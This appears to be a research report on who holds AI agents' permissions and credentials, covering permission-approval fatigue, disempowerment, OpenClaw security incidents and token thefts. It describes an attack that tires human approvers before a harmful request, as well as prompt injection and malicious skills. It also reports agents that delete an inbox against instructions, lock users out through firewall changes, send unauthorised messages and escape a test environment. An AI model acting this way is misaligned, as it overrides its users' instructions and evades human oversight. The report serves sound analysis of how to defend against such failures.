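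Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher, since people tend not to admit this. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so their low attention to routine requests may be partly deliberate.

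### When a high approval rate means nobody is reading

An approval rate can't show whether people read what they approve. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of which are harmful. A careful reviewer refuses nine of the harmful ones and approves everything else. A careless reviewer reads nothing and refuses nine requests at random. Both have an approval rate of 99.1%, but the careful reviewer stops 90% of the harmful requests, while the careless one stops about 1% on average.

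The careful reviewer in this example resembles OpenAI's automated reviewer, a separate model that checks Codex's requests to act outside its restricted workspace. In tests by Trębacz and colleagues, it approved 99.1% of real requests and caught 90.3% of invented cases in which the agent overstepped. Claude Code users, who approved 97% of requests, could therefore have been supervising well if nearly all of those requests were harmless.

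The most direct way to test whether people catch dangerous permission requests is to plant some. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

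Human review added very little to the automated check, since the testers had refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through.

Anthropic published these results while promoting auto mode. The testers' own files weren't at risk, so people guarding their own work would probably do better than 13.6%. The test also used only dangerous commands, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. OpenAI's results are more informative because they also give the approval rate for real requests. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large, and the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fading attention.

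This decline implies that asking more often can make people less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same point using a model rather than a human study. In a rough calculation from Anthropic's figures, a user who sees all 60 of an agent's requests has about a 5% chance of stopping a dangerous one near the end. If a filter passes on only ten requests, the user has a 17% chance of stopping the dangerous one if it is among them. If the filter includes it 90% of the time, the overall chance is 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%. That is three times as high but still poor, so the filter should also be able to block some actions itself.

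Attackers could exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire the person giving approval. For example, an instruction planted on a fare page might make an agent request approval for 40 harmless actions before a harmful one.

The time people take to decide is easier to measure. Nobody can read a 40-word request in half a second, so a log full of half-second approvals is good evidence that the user isn't reading. A slow approval is weaker evidence that the user is reading, since they may have been away from the screen. Even people who visibly check an agent's work can miss errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded the gaze, clicks and pulse of 36 people supervising a coding agent. Participants readily noticed errors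 that caused a visible failure. They often missed silent ones, while feeling very confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the fault.

Standing grants need different measurements. If a traveller connected an agent to 12 services and it has used only three of them in the past 90 days, the other nine grants create risk without much benefit. A service could count such unused grants from its own records. It could also measure how long users take to revoke access after an agent's maker announces a security flaw, as Sheng and colleagues did for token approvals. Nobody appears to have published either figure for AI agents. Both would be particularly useful for comparing types of custody, because they show whether users who can revoke access actually do so.

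### Gradual disempowerment and reversible delegation

The growing number of standing grants raises the larger question of whether people can lose control through a long series of convenient steps. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies could. It starts from the idea that economies and governments serve people both because people can influence them directly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. A state that relies on taxes from its citizens' wages has to keep those citizens reasonably productive and content.

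If AI does most of the work, that dependence disappears, and people also have less money and leverage to exert influence directly. This can happen even if nobody wants it, because a company that insists on close human oversight becomes slower than its competitors and either gives up the oversight or loses business. The effects also reinforce one another, since companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. People might permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect important decisions, even if no AI system ever seizes power.

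The "authority creep" that Bucci and colleagues describe is a small-scale version of the mechanism that concerns Kulveit and colleagues at the level of civilisation. Each new permission a traveller gives a booking agent saves time, and the traveller never decides to hand over their travel arrangements as a whole.

The natural reply is that people who can reverse a delegation haven't lost control. People who hire an accountant stop checking every receipt, but they can still dismiss the accountant. Anthropic's study of autonomy similarly argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters rather than approving every action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, and need not increase it just because the agent becomes more capable.

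Some evidence supports this reply. Experienced users of Claude Code still interrupt it, and people often reject its plans. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team subscriptions from 14 August 2026, but users can switch back with a keyboard shortcut.

Being able to revoke a permission helps much less if the user doesn't notice that anything is wrong. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study re-engaged after visible failures but often missed silent ones, and a slow drift towards more expensive airlines would be silent. Withdrawing a permission also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, as when an agent emails a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a week would take four that nobody can undo. The rate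 for personal agents may well be higher, because almost half of the actions in the sample were software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version.

Going back to working without AI also becomes harder over time. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews said their coding skills were getting "rusty" because they generated everything with AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect skills to decline on a large scale as people and companies stop investing in those they think AI will soon replace.

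Competition is the best reason to doubt that reversibility is enough. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25% more code changes. Those who chose it may have been more productive anyway, but if auto mode causes even part of the difference, a programmer who reads every request completes fewer changes. Programmers could return to manual approval at any time, but they have a reason not to while their colleagues keep using auto mode.

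In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice changes, organise against them and sometimes reverse them, so it would be historically unusual for matters to worsen smoothly without serious opposition. As a modest example, European regulators intervened when Meta barred rival chatbots from WhatsApp. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate the objection, replying that economic pressure would also weaken the politics and culture through which people might resist.

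The studies of permissions support a narrower version of the worry, that people keep the power to refuse or revoke permissions but use it unreliably unless something visibly goes wrong. The studies can't settle a dispute about whole societies, because they cover months rather than decades, and mostly programmers.

### Fatigue and dependence on one company

People tire of permission requests whether they or a platform holds the keys. The testers who approved dangerous commands were in much the same position as someone who keeps an agent and credentials on a laptop at home. A traveller who hosts an agent and sees 60 requests a day would presumably stop reading them too.

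Dependence on one company is a separate problem from tiredness. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Heavy use alone doesn't prove dependence, since some of these people could switch to Codex in an afternoon. A traveller could test their dependence by booking a flight with their usual provider switched off and seeing how long it takes. A self-hosted agent tied to one company's model could fail this test too, though its memory and instructions would still be on the user's own disk.

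Remedies for fatigue include asking reviewers fewer questions, enforcing firm limits and giving reviewers breaks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether people's acceptance rates change as they tire, and having them regularly do the task without AI. This practice would also reduce dependence, because it preserves the skills people need to leave.

Other remedies for fatigue can make users more dependent on the company that provides the agent. When the company's model decides which requests a user sees, the company gains more of the power to limit the agent. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in transparency and user control, particularly between the proposals and the commercial products. Yan summarises the paper's finding about current products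 as a choice between repeated approvals and automated review that users can't inspect. In auto mode, the user's own rules still apply first, except that Anthropic's software ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. This exception makes users safer but also lets the company overrule a permission they deliberately gave.

Users can run a filter without depending on the company that made it. OpenAI has published the code of its automated reviewer, so someone who hosts their own agent could adapt it to run with another company's model or a local one. They would have to retest it, because Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and what the user wanted. A small local model might let more dangerous actions through, but it would do as badly as Anthropic's testers only if it missed more than 86% of them.

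## Incident reports from agents that users host themselves

OpenClaw is the best-documented agent that people run on their own machines. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released the open-source program in November 2025 as Clawdbot, and it got its present name in January 2026. Its main program, the gateway, runs continuously and links the user's chat apps to a language model. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), when the user sends a message over WhatsApp or Telegram, the gateway collects the chat history, the available skills and the permitted tools, and passes them to the model. The agent can also run programs on the machine. A traveller at an airport could text it to rebook a flight, and it would use the airline login and email account on a laptop at home.

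Nearly everything the agent needs is in one folder on the user's laptop. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, the folder may contain credentials for chat apps, access and refresh tokens for connected services, and transcripts of past conversations. Any program that can read the user's files can read the transcripts, so the documentation advises users to encrypt the whole disk.

People extend OpenClaw with add-ons called skills, which they share through a marketplace called ClawHub. *VeriGrey* (2026) points out that anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill, and that an agent can add skills to itself without being asked.

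### Weaknesses that users and developers reported

For *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected more than 25,000 posts, dated January to July 2026, from 13 Reddit forums, and 358 security issues from OpenClaw's GitHub repository. Two language models screened the Reddit posts, and the researchers reviewed the 1,218 that both flagged. They kept 162 posts and 180 GitHub issues and matched them to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, identifying 521 weaknesses. Two people checked each report independently, and a third settled disagreements.

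| Category | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 35.3% | Open gateways, weak logins, agents exceeding their permissions |
| Exposure | 18.4% | Keys, chats or files that leak into outputs or logs |
| Injection | 16.7% | Prompt injection and other unchecked input |
| Execution | 11.7% | Unsafe or malicious skills and other add-ons |
| Secrets | 6.7% | Poorly protected passwords and keys |
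| Network | 4.2% | Services that outsiders can reach |
| Resources | 3.5% | Runaway tasks that use up money or computing power |
| Monitoring | 3.5% | Missing logs, alerts and approvals |

Some posters described their own mishaps. One user's agent sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another user's agent got stuck in a loop overnight and used about two million tokens (the units of text that model suppliers charge for) in six hours. Other posters shared news or warned of possible attacks. The user quoted in the study's title was explaining what a malicious email *could* do. The percentages therefore describe what people discuss. Akhond and colleagues did not test whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses.

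A report that describes several weaknesses also counts several times, so a long post listing many problems with OpenClaw affects the percentages more than a precise report of a single bug. Reddit posts averaged two weaknesses each and GitHub issues about one.

The study may have missed many reports. Akhond and colleagues checked 200 random posts that both models had rejected and found no relevant ones. At 95% confidence, up to 1.5% of the rejected posts could still be relevant. At that upper limit, the study would have missed about 360 reports among the roughly 24,000 rejected posts, more than twice as many as it found on Reddit. The researchers treat their counts as lower bounds.

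### Counts of exposed gateways

A gateway normally needs to accept connections only from the user's own machine. If it's open to the internet without a password, a stranger can give the agent orders. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 gateways visible from the internet on 31 January 2026, but most of them required a token. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) cites scans from around the same time that found over 900 gateways with no authentication.

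Later counts differ widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations on 28,663 internet addresses. The company linked 549 of them to earlier breach activity, though this doesn't show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw.

*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports that SecurityScorecard's count of exposed OpenClaw installations peaked at 135,000 in February. CyberDesserts found 63,070 in Censys' data on 31 March and concluded that exposure had fallen by 53%, but this compares scans by two different companies. The Censys figures alone nearly tripled between January and March, although those two searches looked for different features, so it is uncertain whether exposure rose or fell. *ASTELD* (2026) cites checks from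 late March that found about 500,000 installations, eight times as many as CyberDesserts found.

About half of the 63,070 agents found in the scan were on servers belonging to Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. An agent that its user "self-hosts" may therefore run on a rented machine that the cloud company can switch off. The share among all users is probably lower, because a scan is less likely to find a laptop behind a home router.

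In January, OpenClaw's gateway already accepted only local connections by default. *ASTELD* attributes exposure to misconfigured containers (packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run), cloud installations and deliberate choices by users. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels now answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message. OpenClaw's container images still accept outside connections by default, and the documentation tells users to add authentication.

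Version 2.0, released in August 2026, goes further, with a setup program that stops a network installation if it would expose the gateway without authentication (Pogorelec, 2026, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*). Other defaults are still permissive. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, the new version's sandbox for untrusted code is off by default. The new secrets store is unencrypted.

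### Flawed skills and scanners that disagree

A malicious skill can use whatever permissions the agent has. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) reports that Cisco found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 publicly available agent skills. Careless authors can also leave vulnerabilities, so this figure doesn't measure how many skills are malicious.

Malicious skills are difficult to identify. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites an analysis of 67,453 ClawHub submissions by three scanners. More than 80% of the suspicious skills were flagged by only one scanner, and all three agreed on just 0.69%. The scanners look for different things, such as bundled malware or risky instructions. The paper also cites a test in which simpler checks missed up to 89% of malicious skills when the danger lay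 in written instructions or in how several parts worked together.

If ClawHub blocked only skills that all three scanners flagged, it would let nearly all the suspicious ones through. Blocking any skill that one scanner flagged would catch more malicious skills but also block more skills from honest authors. OpenClaw's founder writes on the project's blog that the ClawHub team closed more than 700 moderation cases in a month, about 460 of which were appeals from authors whose skills the automated check had wrongly flagged.

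Some users avoid the marketplace altogether. One Reddit commenter in Akhond and colleagues' study advised others to write their own skills, which is practical for programmers but not for most travellers.

### What users have to do for themselves

Self-hosting makes the user responsible for installing security updates. OpenClaw version 2026.1.29 fixed a flaw that let an attacker take over an agent if its user clicked a malicious link. The attack worked even if the gateway wasn't open to the internet, because the link made OpenClaw send its access token to the attacker. A hosted provider could have fixed the flaw for everyone at once, but each OpenClaw user had to install the new version.

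Steinberger reports that researchers filed 1,309 security advisories between 10 January and 30 April 2026. OpenClaw published 535 of them, nearly five a day, and closed 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. Steinberger has an interest in playing down the problems, but the number of advisories is a poor measure of danger. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that a later audit by the security company Trail of Bits found 24 vulnerabilities, two serious and none critical. OpenClaw fixed the ones that needed action.

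Users must also notice a break-in and revoke every credential the thief could have copied. Claw Times recounts a VentureBeat story about a criminal who offered to sell access to a chief executive's OpenClaw machine. The buyer would get the agent's conversations, the company's production database and keys to a trading account. To shut a thief out, the executive would have to cancel each credential at the service that issued it. A hosted provider could at least end all the sessions on its own computers at once.

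Encryption solves only part of the storage problem. The Cloud Security Alliance lists unencrypted tokens and keys as a critical threat and recommends storing them in the operating system's encrypted keychain. Full-disk encryption protects a laptop stolen while switched off, but it doesn't stop malware on a running machine, because the system decrypts files for any program allowed to read them. An agent that works overnight can't ask its sleeping owner for a password each time it needs a credential. A separate custodian like the one in SUDP would help more, because the agent never sees the credential.

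Zheng and colleagues write that people without technical training may not understand the danger, may not know what to do about it, or may be unable to carry out the steps. An easier setup could make this worse by attracting more inexperienced users, although it also prevents some of their mistakes. Many Reddit commenters recommended giving the agent narrower permissions or isolating it on a separate machine. Akhond and colleagues conclude that users are making up for missing safeguards that developers should build in.

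OpenClaw is also designed for a single trusted operator per gateway, according to its documentation, so people who share an agent may share its access to files and accounts. Version 2.0 lets several people work in one session, but its controls are not a security boundary. After the owner withdraws someone's access, it can briefly still appear available, until the display refreshes or the gateway rejects an action.

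### Failures that can happen under any custody

Prompt injection can mislead both self-hosted and hosted agents, but where the agent runs affects how much damage it can do. An OpenClaw agent without a sandbox may be able to read every file on the user's laptop, whereas a hosted agent on its own cloud computer can reach only the files and accounts the user has connected.

Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that deleted its user's entire inbox after being told not to delete any emails. The conversation had grown too long for the model, and the software dropped this instruction when it compressed the text. In a test by Deng, Zhang and colleagues (*Taming OpenClaw*, 2026), an agent given a vague request for a security check changed the firewall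 and restarted services until nobody could reach the system.

A hosted agent with the same memory limits could make the same mistakes. In the inbox case, a mail token without permission to delete would have prevented the loss wherever the agent ran. A hosted provider or a careful self-hoster might also have kept a backup.

In February, *Agents of Chaos* reported that twenty researchers had attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objects that the researchers had switched off safeguards and given the agents broad access. His objection is fair, because tests of weakly protected agents don't show how often such failures happen to ordinary users. But some users also switch off safeguards. Deng and colleagues found that users can disable both the sandbox and the check on plugin signatures.

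### Who can stop an agent that harms others

Someone could use a self-hosted agent to send thousands of threatening messages, or a thief could hijack a traveller's agent to do the same. The OpenClaw project can remove a harmful skill from ClawHub and release a safer version, but it can't make anyone install the update. A malicious user can also edit the code to remove its safeguards.

If the agent uses a hosted model, the model's supplier has a good chance of noticing a problem, because the agent sends the supplier the text of its tasks. The supplier can refuse the agent's requests or close the account. But OpenClaw works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others, so a user blocked by one supplier can try another.

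| Who can act | Provider-hosted agent | Own agent on a rented server, hosted model | Own agent at home, local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Can stop the agent and the account | – | – |
| Model supplier | Often the same company | Can refuse requests until the user switches | – |
| Cloud company | Can shut down the server | Can shut down the server | – |
| Service | Can block the account or messages | Can block the account or messages | Can block the account or messages |
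| Internet provider | Little use | Little use | Can cut off the home connection |
| Police | Can ask the provider for records | Can ask the supplier and cloud company for records | Must trace the user through services or the internet provider |

When an agent runs on a local model on a home computer, no company sees its instructions or can withhold the model. A service can still close the agent's account, as Wikipedia did with TomWikiAssist, but only after recognising the abuse, and the agent may continue elsewhere. The internet provider can cut off the whole household, but this is excessive for a minor offence, and the user can get around it by switching to a phone connection. The police can seize the computer, but they have to find it first, and it may be in another country.

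A hijacked agent is easier to deal with if someone can reach its owner, who presumably wants it to stop. A company that hosts agents can email its customers. A researcher who finds an open gateway at a home IP address usually doesn't know who owns it and has to ask the internet provider to pass on a warning.

Investigators also need reliable records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that they must be able to establish what an agent did, in what context, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible, and that they must be able to trust the evidence. They can't trust an ordinary log on the user's own disk because the user can edit it.

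Hash-chaining makes a log harder to edit because each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. But a user who controls the whole log can recalculate all the fingerprints after the change. If the software sent the latest fingerprint to an outside party every hour, that party could later show that someone had rewritten the log, without learning anything about the messages. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking each action beforehand and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Such a log could also help an innocent traveller show that a hidden instruction had misled the agent, though someone who planned to abuse an agent would turn the log off.

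None of the sources on OpenClaw's security discussed here documents a confirmed case of someone deliberately using a self-hosted agent to harm others. The table is therefore an analysis of who could intervene, with little evidence of how quickly or how often they would.

### Privacy, choice of model and separate stores

Some benefits of self-hosting depend on where the model runs. Pogorelec notes that the supplier of a hosted model still receives every message, even in OpenClaw's incognito mode, which keeps conversations out of the normal transcript. A local model avoids this, and the setup in version 2.0 can find suitable ones through Ollama and LM Studio, two programs for running models locally.

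Users who run a model locally also have to secure it. ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026) summarises a report that NemoClaw, Nvidia's tool for running OpenClaw, had left the local model server open to outsiders. Attackers could add lasting instructions that neither the agent nor its user would see. Nvidia had fixed the problem on Mac and Linux by late August, but not on Windows.

Users also have more choice of models. They can use a cheaper one for sorting mail and a better one for booking flights, and switch if a supplier raises its prices, although suppliers can restrict which subscriptions work with OpenClaw. Users can also open the agent's memory files, correct a false preference and keep a backup, whereas users of dots can't currently view or delete individual memories. This is easier because the files are unencrypted, which also worries security researchers.

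Keeping credentials on separate machines limits the damage from a single break-in, as it does with cryptocurrency wallets. Suppose 100,000 people each host an agent, and thieves break into 1% of the agents a year, which makes 1,000 victims. A provider with 100,000 users would average the same number of victims per year if thieves broke in once a century and took everything, but all 100,000 would lose their credentials at once. Self-hosting loses some of this advantage if every agent has the same flaw, because an attacker can automate the theft.

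Users who host their own agents can still recreate a central store of credentials without meaning to. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* reports that within days, the site's misconfigured database had exposed the records of more than 32,000 agents, including keys and private messages. Self-hosting an agent didn't protect any credentials that its user had also given to Moltbook.

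### The users who had no trouble

Nobody knows how many people use OpenClaw, so the Reddit posts and advisories can't show how likely a user is to be harmed. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* refers to hundreds of thousands of active installations, while Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, writes of millions of users. The 162 Reddit posts would amount to one for every 1,850 people if there were 300,000 users, or one for every 18,500 if there were three million. These figures are not incident rates, because many posts were only warnings and most victims probably never posted, including any who didn't notice that their agent had leaked a password.

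The reports can't show whether hosted agents are safer either. OpenClaw's code and many of its bug reports are public, and researchers gain recognition for finding flaws in such a popular program. A flaw in Dots or Muse may become public only if the company discloses it or someone outside the company notices it. OpenClaw could therefore have far more reported problems even if its users were harmed less.

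A useful comparison would follow random samples of new OpenClaw and Dots users for several months, including those who had no problems, and record any losses, lockouts and unwanted agent actions. OpenAI could sample Dots users from its subscriber list, but people can download and run OpenClaw without becoming anyone's customer, so researchers would first have to find its users.

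## Incident reports from permissions that platforms hold or can withdraw

People who host their own agents can still depend on a company for the model. In early 2026, many OpenClaw users ran their agents on Anthropic's model Claude and paid a flat monthly fee of up to $200. Developers can also use Claude with a credential called an API key, and Anthropic then charges them by the token. Between January and April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat-fee plans for third-party agents.

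### Anthropic and Google restrict outside agents

Subscribers had been signing in to Claude through OAuth from outside tools such as OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. These tools identified themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, which the subscription covers. On 9 January, Anthropic began checking whether requests came from Claude Code and rejected the rest. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said outside tools caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic couldn't diagnose, according to VentureBeat. According to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* (2026), a developer's blog post, Anthropic rewrote its consumer terms in February to forbid this use of subscriptions, and in March it sent legal demands to OpenCode, which removed the feature.

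In April, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw and similar tools, so OpenClaw users had evidently found ways around the January block. This time Anthropic cited capacity, and Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) dates the change to 4 April, and The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) dates it to 5 April.

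The capacity argument is plausible, since an agent can call the model all night while a person has to stop and read. The size of Anthropic's losses is less certain. The blog post estimates that a $200 subscriber could use $1,000 to $5,800 worth of Claude at API prices, presumably per month. The Next Web gives nearly the same range for a single day of OpenClaw, which would be about thirty times as much.

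Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, accused Anthropic of copying his features and then locking out open source. He had joined OpenAI in February, so he too had an interest in the dispute. A limit based purely on capacity would cap each subscriber's usage whichever program they chose. Anthropic moved partway towards this in May, when it announced monthly credits of $20 to $200 for automated use from 15 June. But the credits buy usage at API prices, while people using Claude Code interactively kept the subscription's more generous limits.

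Subscribers could still use the model, but no longer at the subscription price. API keys worked throughout, and from April subscribers could also pay for "extra usage" on top of their plan. Anthropic gave them a one-time credit worth a month's fee and offered refunds. The Next Web estimates the new cost at $0.50 to $2 per task. At that rate, an agent that does 20 tasks a day would cost $300 to $1,200 a month, while a traveller who only books an occasional flight would pay very little.

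Users who didn't want to pay more could keep their agents and switch to another company's model. OpenAI let its subscribers use their plans in OpenCode.

Google went further in February, when it cut off subscribers who had connected OpenClaw through the login for Antigravity, its coding agent. They lost Google's own coding tools as well as the connection to OpenClaw. A subscriber paying $250 a month reported in *Gemini API Access Disabled (403 ToS) After Using OpenClaw Agent*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that Gemini still worked in a browser. Google later restored all the affected accounts automatically, but its terms still forbade using OpenClaw this way.

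### WeChat and the Doubao phone

A service can also block an agent even when the user and the agent's provider both want it to work. In December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, a phone with ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, built into the operating system. The assistant read the screen and tapped buttons as a person would, so it didn't need app developers' cooperation. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reported that when owners used the assistant to operate the messaging app WeChat, WeChat showed them a warning about their "login environment" and logged them out. WeChat's owner, Tencent, denied targeting the phone and suggested that it had triggered existing security controls. ByteDance then disabled the assistant in financial and gaming apps, according to *ByteDance AI Smartphone Triggers App Restrictions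 and User Harms in China* (OECD, 2025).

Before letting the assistant on its next phone, the NaviX Ultra, use other companies' apps, ByteDance published a protocol that let developers refuse it access to a whole app, a page or a particular action. It kept the assistant out of those apps for 30 days, after which it would gradually treat silence as permission. When the period ended on 14 October 2026, 151 apps had refused, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026). These included WeChat, the shopping site Taobao, the payment service Alipay and several banks' apps.

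The published list includes no reasons. Zhang and Xu cite WeChat as their example of a service where other people's privacy weighs against delegation. Privacy is a good reason for caution on a messaging app but a much weaker one on a shopping site.

Advertising is another likely motive. TMTPost's *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* counts 155 refusals, 114 of them by Tencent, Alibaba, Kuaishou and Meituan. Analysts interviewed for the article pointed out that an agent can order a meal or book a hotel room without the user seeing any advertisements. Alibaba's own assistant, Qwen, can order through Taobao's quick-delivery service, while 23 Alibaba apps refuse Doubao. Alibaba could make a security argument more convincing by publishing the conditions Qwen had to meet and letting Doubao try to meet them.

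The assistant can still do part of the flight errand. One owner had it read an itinerary and then look for flights and hotels on Ctrip, a travel app that hadn't refused it. A competing phone from the AI company StepFun uses only the interfaces that apps open to it. Nearly a hundred companies cooperate, but they decide which of their services it can use. Meituan, for example, opened its courier service but not its restaurant deliveries. TMTPost also reports a refusal outside China, in which Amazon blocked Meta's Muse 13 days after its launch.

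Phone owners may lose access to an app just because their phone has an agent on it. In late September, Honor of Kings, a Tencent game, repeatedly logged out NaviX Ultra owners and briefly banned some of them. ByteDance maintains that the phone's assistant never operated the game. A technology blogger quoted by TMTPost suspects that the game's security software reacted to the phone's ability to read the screen, but nobody has confirmed the cause. Owners could play again by 2 October.

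### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

Drift, a product of the software company Salesloft, is an AI chatbot for company websites. It passes promising enquiries to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. To do this, Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts, and in many cases for email and other services.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and later stole the tokens from Drift's systems. According to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the intruder used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, and searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. On 9 August, the intruder also used them to read email in a small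 number of Google Workspace accounts.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. This protected every customer at once, including those that hadn't noticed the intrusion. Few were likely to notice, because the thief's requests used valid tokens from an application the customers had approved.

But the revocation came two days after the last theft that Google recorded, so the thief may already have finished. It also didn't cover Drift's connections to other services. Google confirmed on 28 August that the thief had used the tokens for Drift's email connection, 19 days after their first known use, and only then revoked them. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the thief had tokens for hundreds of services, and Google advised customers to invalidate all of them. Customers also had to replace any passwords in the stolen data,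 because revoking the tokens didn't disable those passwords.

By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the theft affected them. eSecurity Planet's *GitHub Breach Exposed 700+ Companies in Months-Long Attack* (2025) puts the total at over 700. Cutting off the thief also disrupted legitimate use. Salesforce blocked Drift from its platform, and Salesloft temporarily took Drift offline. SecurityWeek reports that Salesforce restored its connection with Salesloft on 7 September.

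Central revocation shortened each company's exposure considerably, but by a rough calculation the single theft still caused as much total exposure as hundreds of separate break-ins. If the thief could reach all 700 companies for the 12 days from 8 to 20 August, their combined exposure was 8,400 company-days. If a thief instead broke into companies one at a time and each took 30 days to notice, it would take 280 break-ins to cause as much exposure.

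### Similar breaches in 2026

Context.ai offered an office suite whose AI agents could act in users' other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the company found an intruder in its systems in March, informed one customer and shut the product down. In April, it learned that the intruder had probably also stolen users' OAuth tokens. One of the tokens belonged to an employee of Vercel, a web hosting company, who had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All".

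According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used this access to take over the employee's Google account and then get into Vercel's systems, where some customers had stored keys and passwords. Those customers' credentials were exposed because one employee of their hosting company had tried an AI tool. Shutting down a product doesn't revoke tokens that somebody has already copied. Vercel similarly warned customers that deleting their accounts wouldn't protect them unless they first replaced the exposed keys.

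Even security companies leave powerful tokens with their suppliers. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June, attackers used OAuth tokens from Klue, a business intelligence company, to reach its customers' Salesforce data. At least five cybersecurity firms confirmed that the breach had affected them.

In October, a breach of OpenCode's Console may have exposed 1.4% of users' keys for AI models, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). Thieves use such keys to run models at someone else's expense, a practice Arghire calls "LLM-jacking" in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (2026).

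WorkOS, which provides login systems for other companies, traced one of the breaches Arghire covered to a security researcher whose AI agent had escaped its testing environment, according to the company's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026).

### When the company holding the data fails

A company that holds users' data can also go bankrupt, as several cryptocurrency exchanges did. Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* notes that it had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. A bankrupt company normally sells its assets to pay creditors, and Character.AI had many private conversations. TechSpot reports that forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats.

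In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company says the service will keep running and user data will move with it. The transfer excludes the accounts and data of users under 18.

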